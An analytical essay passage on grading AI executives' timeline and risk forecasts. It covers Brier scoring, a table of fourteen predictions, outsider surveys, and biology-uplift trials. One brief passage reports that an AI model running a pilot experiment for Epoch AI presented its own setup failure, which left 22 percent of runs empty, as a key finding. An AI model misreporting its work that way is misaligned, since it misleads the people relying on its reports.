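A verdict of "miss" treats a confident mistake and a tentative one alike. The Brier score corrects for this. It is the squared gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Zero is perfect and lower is better. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 every time.

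Amodei gave no probability, so the scorer has to supply a range. A person who says "I think we'll be there" presumably finds it more likely than not, and most people who were much more than 90 percent sure would drop the "I think." A range of 60 to 90 percent therefore seems reasonable. A miss then scores between 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.9² = 0.81, while a hit would have scored between 0.16 and 0.01. Redwood Research assumed that Amodei's middle estimate was four and a half months and inferred that he gave the forecast about a 65 percent chance of coming true within six months, which makes the score for a miss 0.42. All of these scores for a miss are worse than the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast would get.

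One score says little about a forecaster, since someone who says 70 percent and is perfectly calibrated will still be wrong three times in ten. The average over many claims says more, and the formula has a property that makes it well suited to people who might shade their forecasts. Suppose a speaker privately believes that an event has probability q but announces p. The score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

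The last term depends only on what the speaker believes, so speakers get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. An executive who thinks an event has a 50 percent chance but tells an audience 90 percent adds 0.16 to the expected score. Saying 10 percent would add the same amount, so the score penalizes overstating a risk as much as understating it.

A claim that something "could" happen can't be scored this way, because the word is compatible with any probability above zero. If the event doesn't happen, a scorer who reads "could" as 5 percent records a score of 0.0025, and one who reads it as 90 percent records 0.81. The speaker can take credit if the event happens and lose nothing if it doesn't. Amodei's twelve-month prediction has the same problem because he said "may," and Redwood rightly complains that people often repeat it as though he had said "will."

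Statements that something "could" happen within a year are still useful in quantity. Given enough of them from one company, a scorer can count how many came true, and readers will then know roughly how likely an event is when that company says it "could" happen. But asking for a number is much simpler. Amodei volunteered one at the same event, when he said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or maybe four years. Once the deadline passes, anyone can calculate the forecast's Brier score, on which lower is better. It will be 0.04 to 0.09 if he was right and 0.49 to 0.64 if he was wrong. Legislators could ask for probabilities like this in the written questions they send witnesses after a hearing.

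### How scoring goes wrong

The 90 percent prediction is famous largely because it looked like a blunder, which is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from it. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), the blogger John Gruber wrote that he had marked the claim on his calendar a year earlier, "suspecting it would make for a laugh." When the day came, six months after the prediction's deadline, he decided that AI might well be generating 90 percent of new code, or more, and that Amodei had been wrong mainly in making it sound too simple. A list of claims that people saved because they sounded absurd is a biased sample, so a forecaster's average score on it would mean very little.

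Companies select in the other direction, citing predictions that came true. At the Council event, Amodei recalled his circle's predictions from around 2019 that within five years AI models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. He also recalled the objections, which turned out to be wrong, but mentioned none of the circle's predictions that had failed. A scorer can avoid both kinds of selection by choosing the sources first, such as every hearing and every policy submission over two years, and then logging every forecast in them, including the unremarkable ones.

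When a speaker repeats a forecast, a workable rule is to make one entry for each combination of event and deadline and list the dates of any repeats underneath. If an executive makes the same forecast in ten interviews and it fails, counting ten misses exaggerates the error, because all ten came from one belief, while counting one miss without the dates hides whether the speaker had reason to change the forecast along the way. "Six months away," said in January and again in July, makes two entries because the deadlines differ, and by July the January forecast has already failed. A new event also gets a new entry. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That goes well beyond writing 90 percent of the code, so it belongs with the wider record of timeline predictions and doesn't change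 the score of the earlier one.

People also redefine claims after the result is known. Amodei's prediction first covered "the code", then code at Anthropic and some of its partners, and then code at many of Anthropic's teams. Any of these would have been a respectable prediction in March 2025, but the scope narrowed afterwards, and each step made the claim easier to call true. Critics do this too. Amodei complained in September 2025 that people thought the prediction had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. His complaint was fair, because he had said from the start that programmers would still have work to do.

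Redwood Research was more troubled by Amodei's failure to admit that his forecast was wrong than by the forecast itself. It approved of his making predictions, and worried that its own criticism might discourage specific ones. If specific predictions bring only ridicule, executives will learn to hedge with words like "could," which make their claims harder to score.

Scoring a claim also depends on who supplies the deciding figure. Nearly every number for Anthropic's code comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding tool and benefits when the share looks high. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the June report appeared as the company was preparing to go public. Looser numbers also spread more widely than careful ones. TechSpot reported that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said "90%-plus" on a podcast. When the June report gave a figure of more than 80 percent for merged code,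 The Decoder put "over 90" in the headline and the lower figure in the text. To Anthropic's credit, its report led with the lower figure.

When outsiders can't measure something themselves, the best substitute is a company figure that is clearly defined and exposes the company to some legal risk if it is misleading. By that standard, the amended prospectus ranks first and the podcast last. In 2025, Redwood Research asked for an official figure with a definition of what was counted, and the June footnote more or less provided one.

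Even an accurate figure can mislead if listeners take it to measure something else. Gruber mainly argued that AI writes a great deal of software that nobody would otherwise have written, so its share can rise without people writing any less. By Anthropic's figures, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who still typed as much as in 2024 would have written an eighth of that code and AI about 88 percent, even though AI had replaced none of the engineer's typing. For the third quarter, Europa Press gives an average of more than 45 times the 2024 level, at which the same engineer's share would be about 2 percent. Redwood counts this extra code as AI-written if it is the kind that employees might have produced, which seems right for scoring a claim about shares. But Amodei was answering a question about jobs, and a share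 of code is much weaker evidence about jobs than his audience probably assumed.

The code figure is also weak evidence of how much of the research AI does. The prospectus gives over 90 percent for September 2026. That same month, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Both numbers could be correct, but a legislator who heard only the code figure might think that AI was already doing nearly all of the company's research.

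Claude now writes over 90 percent of Anthropic's code, but the record should still show Amodei's forecast as a miss and note how late the event was, here up to eighteen months instead of six. He was right about the direction, but in early 2025 plenty of people expected AI to write most code eventually, and what his forecast added was the date. If a late arrival counts as a hit, a forecast can never fail, because there is always more time. The delay matters a lot to a legislator deciding whether to act this session, but somebody drafting a law to last ten years would have been better served by Amodei's forecast than by that of a skeptic who expected no such change.

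### A precise date and an undefined target

Many timeline claims rest on trends in published measurements, such as test scores or the computing power used in training. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from such data, found that the data couldn't support a forecast, and audited the evidence instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems, 12 versions of standard tests and 144 dated events, up to August 12, 2026. Costa examined whether the public record is good enough to project a date from a trend, and didn't score company statements.

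A forecaster who wants to predict ability from computing power needs systems for which both are known. Costa measured ability by the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a time horizon and an estimate of training compute. Developers of closed models had mostly stopped disclosing compute, so 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, had no estimate. None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon.

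The tests can also change, as they did when METR revised its test set. Costa compared the seven systems that had scores on both versions and found a slope of about 1.2 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean that the new version preserved the old proportions. A model with twice another's time horizon on the old version would have about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. The same models therefore appear to progress faster on the new version, so a forecast made on one version can come true early or late on the other. Because the sample is small, the slope could plausibly be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39.

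Costa's third finding is another form of the problem of repeated forecasts. Of the 71 substantive measurements in the record, 52 came from METR's program. This concentration makes the evidence equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's tasks overstate or understate what AI systems can do, dozens of measurements will share the error, and so will every forecast that extrapolates from them.

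The 62 systems are a selection and not a census, so the percentages describe Costa's record and not the whole field. The argument about definitions doesn't depend on them. Costa thinks a dated forecast should come with six things:

1. a definition of the target and of what it covers;
2. the version of the test, and how its scores relate to earlier versions;
3. the exact model, tools and computing budget;
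4. the data that link the trend to the outcome, and what is missing from them;
5. how independent the sources are;
6. a plan, fixed in advance, for checking the method against results.

Without these, Costa writes, "the most precise part of many frontier-AI forecasts may be the date."

In its June report, for example, Anthropic extrapolated METR's trend to suggest that tasks which take a skilled person days "could come into range this year." The deadline is clear, but "come into range" could mean several things. According to a footnote, METR's main measure uses a 50 percent success rate, but an employer who expected to hand over days of work might have assumed a higher one.

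Amodei's forecast had the same weakness, with a deadline of three to six months for a share of "the code." He could have fixed this by writing, "There is a 75 percent chance that Claude will write at least 90 percent of the lines merged into Anthropic's production code during the month ending September 10, 2025." Anthropic could then have checked the forecast against its own records on September 11.

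## Checking claims about timelines and capability

AI executives rarely define their targets well, but they often name a date. As of December 2026, enough of those dates have passed to compare the speakers. The table below scores fourteen predictions. Much of the wording comes from jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong who collects AI predictions every year and grades the old ones. Some predictions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

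Most of these speakers expect AI to advance quickly. Yann LeCun is included for balance because he argued for years, while at Meta, that language models were a dead end. He was the company's chief AI scientist until late 2025. His claims come from interviews with the podcasters Lex Fridman and Alex Kantrowitz and from a panel at Davos. "Supplied" marks a deadline that the speaker left vague.

| Speaker | Date and venue | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by December 5, 2026 | Verdict |
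|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, Meta | January 2022, Fridman's podcast | No model trained only on text will learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | None ("never") | Chatbots got such questions right by 2023 | Miss, too slow |
| Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023, written Senate testimony | In two to three years AI "may facilitate extraordinary insights" in many sciences | July 25, 2026 | Major results in mathematics and cryptography, mostly after the deadline | Partly right, a little too fast |
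| Musk, xAI | March 2024, post on X | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | December 31, 2025 | Better than people at some tasks, worse at others | Miss, too fast |
| Altman, OpenAI | January 2025, Bloomberg interview | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 20, 2029 | No agreed test for AGI | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2025, interview | AI that invents its own scientific hypotheses is "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2030 | AI has proved old conjectures, a lower bar | Open |
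| LeCun, Meta | January 2025, Davos | Within five years nobody sensible will build AI systems around language models | January 2030 | The leading systems still rely on them | Open |
| Anthropic | March 2025, announcement of its White House submission | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | March 31, 2027 (supplied) | Close on some criteria, short on others | Open |
| Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025, Council on Foreign Relations | AI writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months | September 10, 2025 | About half of Anthropic's merged code | Miss, too fast |
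| LeCun, Meta | March 2025, Kantrowitz's podcast | No "country of geniuses" in a data center within two years | March 2027 | Same evidence as for Anthropic's forecast | Open |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | April 2025, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | AI will write most of the code for some of Meta's AI projects in 12 to 18 months | October 2026 | Likely, judging by other developers, but only Meta's own figures could settle it | Unsettled |
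| Musk, xAI | June 2025, Y Combinator event | Digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | December 31, 2026 | People still beat AI at much ordinary office work | Open, heading for a miss |
| Altman, OpenAI | October 2025, livestream | An intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 | September 30, 2026 | OpenAI announced success on September 6 | Hit, by OpenAI's own measure |
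| OpenAI | November 2025, blog post | AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, with more significant ones from 2028 | December 31, 2026 | Discoveries far larger than "very small" | Hit, but too slow |
| Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026, Davos | Perhaps six to twelve months until AI does most or all of software engineering | January 2027 | AI writes most code at leading labs, under human direction | Open |

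Half of these forecasts have not yet come due. Of those that have, Musk and Amodei predicted faster progress than occurred, while LeCun predicted slower progress. OpenAI's forecast of very small discoveries came true, but progress went so far beyond it that it also counts as too slow.

These fourteen predictions were chosen partly for who made them, so they can't be used to calculate anyone's hit rate. Longer lists have the same problem. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 failed predictions from 30 people, including six by Musk, and only two of the 44 were too pessimistic. But it leaves out successful predictions and those without deadlines. Skeptics tend to say "never," as LeCun did about the table, or "not for a long time," which gives them no deadline to miss.

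### The pace of progress in Amodei's 2023 testimony

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, advised senators to make policy for where AI would be in two to three years, because it was moving so fast. He backed this up with some arithmetic. The power of an AI system, he wrote, is roughly the number of chips used to train it, times the speed of the chips, times the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two to five times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every year. Multiplying these gives a range for the yearly growth in power:

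low end: 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 6 times

high end: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Replacing Amodei's factor of 2 with 6 triples both ends of the range, to about 17 and 60. Over three years, annual doubling multiplies efficiency by 8, and sixfold annual growth multiplies it by 216.

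Amodei gave no method for his figure, so the two numbers may not measure quite the same thing. If he was wrong, his figure was too low, which is evidence against the theory that he exaggerates, because he was trying to convince senators that AI was advancing at a "staggering" rate.

He also predicted that by July 2026 AI "may facilitate extraordinary insights in broad swaths of many science and engineering disciplines." AI only has to help with an insight to "facilitate" it, but "broad swaths of many" disciplines would cover much of science and engineering, and people will disagree about which insights are "extraordinary." A generous scorer could count AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system for predicting protein structures, which won its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold is older than the testimony, so Amodei presumably meant something more.

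The best evidence for him comes from mathematics, mostly from November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI's AI produced a computer-checked proof in Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Linford reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed it. According to Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026), a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing in just three days.

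A Claude model working with one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. Anthropic published the attack in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* on July 28, 2026, three days after Amodei's deadline.

The evidence from biology is more modest. A lab made and tested 322 proteins that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 helped design, and 35 of them, about 11 percent, bound to their targets (Linford, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, 2026). Binding is an early step toward a drug, and most candidates that get that far still fail.

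Amodei was therefore roughly right about mathematics and cryptography, though his date was a few months early, and he claimed too much when he extended the forecast to broad swaths of many disciplines. One reason for the difference is probably that a computer can check a proof within hours or days, while a biologist has to make a protein before testing it. Because he said only that this "may" happen, his forecast can't be given a Brier score, but a senator who took his advice in 2023 and planned for much more capable systems would have been better prepared than one who planned for the chatbots available then.

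### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic gave much the same forecast to different audiences, but stated it more firmly to some than to others. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027." In its public announcement of the submission, Anthropic used the words "we expect" and gave the date as late 2026 or early 2027. At the Council on Foreign Relations that month, Amodei gave a window of two to four years, which starts at about the time the announcement's window ends. The table uses the announcement because a forecast that something "could emerge as soon as" a certain date can almost never turn out to be wrong.

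Anthropic defined what it meant by powerful AI, which is unusual for a forecast of this kind. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and be able to use every interface available to a person doing digital work. It would work through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It would also be able to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

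The Nobel criterion is the hardest of these to meet. AI has arguably met it in mathematics, but its abilities are uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top overall score, 166, and a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167.

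Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, so it fell short of even a lower standard than matching Nobel Prize winners.

The criterion can also be read as a much easier test, in which the AI has to match what a laureate could do in a few weeks. A commenter on jessicata's list pointed out that Nobel-winning discoveries take years, while Anthropic promised only tasks of hours, days or weeks.

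Models are closer to meeting the criterion about interfaces. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task. The model's predecessor scored 65.7 percent in about 75 minutes. GPT-6 Astra still failed more than a quarter of the tasks, so it can't yet navigate "all interfaces."

The evidence is better for long tasks. The quantum proof took days, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours (Linford, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, 2026). Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, so this result is stronger evidence of sustained work than of insight.

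The criterion about physical equipment is the hardest to judge. Taken literally, it only requires a model to send commands to a machine, which software has done for decades. Anthropic presumably meant that the model would run experiments well, and designing proteins for a lab to make is not evidence of that.

A strict scorer would probably mark the prediction wrong in March 2027 because of the Nobel criterion, unless models improve quickly over the winter. Amodei seems to have moved the date. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if existing trends continued for "only a year or two longer," which points to 2027 or 2028.

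In March 2025, LeCun claimed nearly the opposite of what Anthropic did, and both claims can be checked at the same time. He called the idea of a country of geniuses in a data center within two years "complete BS." If the strict reading holds, he will have been right about the date. He may still have been wrong about the reason, because he thought language models couldn't reach that level, and they have come much closer than his view would suggest.

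Another forecast in Anthropic's submission was that by 2027, training a single leading model would take computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. This forecast is also unresolved, and people seldom check it. It deserves close attention because Anthropic used it to support a request that the government aim for 50 more gigawatts of power for the AI industry by the same year.

### OpenAI's research intern

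Altman set OpenAI's goals on a livestream in October 2025. He expected an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements." It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

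OpenAI set the target, wrote the definition and measured the result. Fortune (2026) noted that the result rested on the company's own metrics. But OpenAI also published a fair amount of supporting data, some of it unflattering.

The most quoted figure is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly treats this as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace. An agent's time counts toward the total even if it produces nothing useful.

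The success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and found that the success rate generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, so this doesn't disprove the claim, but these tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition.

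OpenAI warned that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't keep up with these metrics, since other parts of the work become bottlenecks. Researchers were each running a record number of experiments, but they also had much more computing power. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents did.

An outside test gives some idea of what an AI "intern" is like. Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A human intern might well do the same, which makes "intern" a lenient target.

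The claim is probably true as OpenAI defined it. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the company will find it harder to exaggerate its success if someone outside it agrees on the test beforehand. The same is true of Altman's forecast of AGI by January 2029, which OpenAI can declare a success whenever it likes if there is no agreed test. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI was already here.

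### How outsiders did

Everyone finds AI hard to predict, so developers' forecasting errors mean little unless they are compared with other people's. The most useful comparison is a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the results with the groups that ran the survey.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
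| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were close on most of the tests, and when they were far off, they had usually underestimated how fast AI would improve. They were not typical, though. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and most were fairly new to the field.

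People with excellent general forecasting records did worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters," people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. According to its 2025 follow-up, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, to an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Caution about AI can therefore make forecasts as inaccurate as hype can, even among people who are good at forecasting other things.

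Enthusiasts outside the companies often expected progress to come faster than it did. Jessicata's list includes a commentator who expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. Another expected a score of 75 percent by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best model reached 37.2 percent. Skeptics can do well when they predict a specific result by a specific date. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025.

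*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is one of the fastest serious forecasts of AI progress. It describes AI taking over AI research by 2027. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its scenario's numbers in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found progress at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario puts a year away would take about a year and a half. The project was grading its own work, but few developers have graded even their own predictions.

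The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, has the longest record of this kind. It has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It judges that its errors were mostly in timing, not direction. For example, in 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. It marked the prediction as a miss, but it later came true.

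Developers' forecasts don't look especially bad compared with those of these groups. Musk has consistently predicted progress too early, and Amodei did the same for coding. But Anthropic and OpenAI underestimated the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the size of AI's discoveries in 2026. The superforecasters expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred. A legislator who ignored the companies and relied on the most careful outsiders would have been unprepared for what models could do by 2025.

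In the survey, forecasters who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later, so accuracy on such questions may not settle the longer-term argument. Both groups could predict test scores, but they disagreed mostly about what happens in the world once the scores are high.

### Capability, use and economic effect

A claim about capability concerns what a model can do in a test. Whether people use it for that task and how it affects output, profits or jobs are separate questions. Executives easily switch between these, as Amodei did when he answered a question about jobs with a forecast about code.

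The table only loosely supports the expectation that developers are more accurate about capability, which they can measure in their own labs. OpenAI's two correct claims were about capability and Amodei's clearest miss was about use, but Musk's incorrect claim was also about capability. None of the claims whose deadlines have passed was about economic effects. The developers' warnings about job losses are, but they belong with the other warnings about risk.

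Outside forecasters' records don't show a simple pattern either. Counting partial hits as half, the State of AI Report scored 75 percent on its forecasts about adoption, products and company behavior, 63 percent on research, and only 38 percent on investment and geopolitics. The categories are small, with just four forecasts each for investment and geopolitics.

Revenue is the clearest exception to the idea that AI's effects lag behind its test scores. According to Epoch AI, the combined revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8 times in 2025, faster than even a group of enthusiasts expected. But revenue measures what customers will pay, which may be a poor guide to how much useful work they get. A panel of experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which appears in jessicata's list, expected AI to assist with 18 percent of work hours by 2030, up from 2 percent, which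 would be a large change, though most work hours would still not involve AI.

Epoch AI has tested the gap between scores and work directly by giving models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research, analyzing data and designing graphics, and grading the results as it would an employee's. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65 percent of the graders' requirements. Hong and colleagues call this "still a failed task," because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at ones that called for judgment. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, with many examples to copy, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

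Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of test scores.

These results are evidence against the claim that AI can already replace office workers, and they are the main reason to expect Musk's superintelligence forecast to fail at the end of the month. But Epoch is one small research group, and its work is unusual. Its standard is also strict, since a draft that needs an hour of correction can still save a day of work.

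The same tests should worry skeptics. If the October and November scores are comparable, the score of Anthropic's best model rose from 65 to 82 percent with a single release. Epoch has also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues expect automation to happen task by task. While a model's work still needs checking and fixing, a person stays on the job and the economic effect is small, but once the work is good enough to accept without changes, the employer can hand over the whole task. Test scores can therefore climb for years with little visible effect on the economy, and a forecaster who takes that small effect as proof that AI doesn't matter could be badly surprised.

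## Checking warnings and reassurances about risk

A warning about risk is harder to check than a prediction that AI will write most code by September, because people may act on the warning and prevent the harm. In the late 1990s engineers warned that computers would misread the year 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and very little broke. People still argue about whether the engineers exaggerated or the repairs worked. Similarly, if an AI company warns of a danger, takes precautions against it, and no harm follows, the warning may have been a false alarm or the precautions may have worked.

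Warnings also need separate scores for capability, use and effect. Use here means whether people who might misuse a system can get its help in practice, given its safeguards and their own skills. Effect means whether anyone got hurt. Precautions mostly reduce use and harm, so a tester can still measure capability by running a model with its safeguards off. Models with downloadable weights are also informative, because users can remove the safeguards. A company that credits its precautions for a year with little harm should be able to show that its models had the capability to cause more.

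### Biology

Amodei told senators in July 2023 that some steps in using biology to cause harm required expert knowledge that people could not find on Google or in a textbook. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to learn whether AI could supply that knowledge, and found that models at the time filled in some of the steps, but unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he warned in his written testimony of "a substantial risk" that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" if nobody adopted suitable safeguards.

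In the spoken version, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, the sentence omits the condition and goes straight from the missing pieces to the many more people who could carry out attacks. A senator who relied on that sentence alone would have heard an unconditional warning.

Amodei's forecast covers July 2025 to July 2026. He put no number on "substantial," so the forecast can't be given a Brier score. He was predicting an ability rather than an attack, so the fair test is whether an AI system without guardrails could, by July 2026, have supplied everything that an amateur lacked.

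*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a direct test. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants had to work out for themselves how to complete laboratory tasks that together stand in for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the trial resembled the unguarded conditions in Amodei's "if" clause.

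Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core workflow (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few finished that the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. People with AI tended to get further, and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, they succeeded more often than people without it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the main result.

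Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

One of the trial's senior authors wrote for METR that the result surprised most subject experts and superforecasters, and that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk. If Anthropic expected too much of AI in the laboratory, so did many people outside the industry.

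AI helped far more when the work took place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift, meaning how much better people do with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, and some problems took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts attempted, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

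These results are compatible, because the novices in the computer study had to find correct answers, while those in the laboratory had to get the physical work right. Which result bears on Amodei's forecast depends on what counts as a "missing piece." He had described knowledge that isn't in textbooks, and the models of mid-2025 already supplied a good deal of it. But he also concluded that AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" able to attempt a large attack. That would require amateurs to succeed in the laboratory, where the models helped little.

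The laboratory trial also took place at the start of the period Amodei's forecast covered, and METR notes that four new leading models came out during it. No trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to be public. The nearest substitute is a test in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic scenario on paper and scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, though the graders found no plan fully workable. The capability part of the forecast was therefore roughly right about knowledge, but nobody has shown that it was right about practical work.

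Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. According to Zhang and colleagues, it did so partly because the model had been notably helpful in planning how to acquire bioweapons during the company's own trials. OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, treating it as highly capable in biology as a precaution, without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

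It is less clear how much these measures limit use. In the computer study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, but only 11 percent had used Opus 4. No large-scale biological attack is publicly known to have relied on AI. Amodei hadn't forecast one, and the main developers have guardrails in place, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence about what would have happened without those guardrails.

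The METR post argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good ones take months to develop. That is a sensible reason to have acted in 2025, but it doesn't make the 2023 warning more accurate.

### Cyberattacks

Skeptics usually point to GPT-2 as a precedent, a model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but declined to publish the full version. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (OpenAI, 2019) cited concern about malicious uses such as fake news, impersonation and spam, which had little to do with hacking. The company published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

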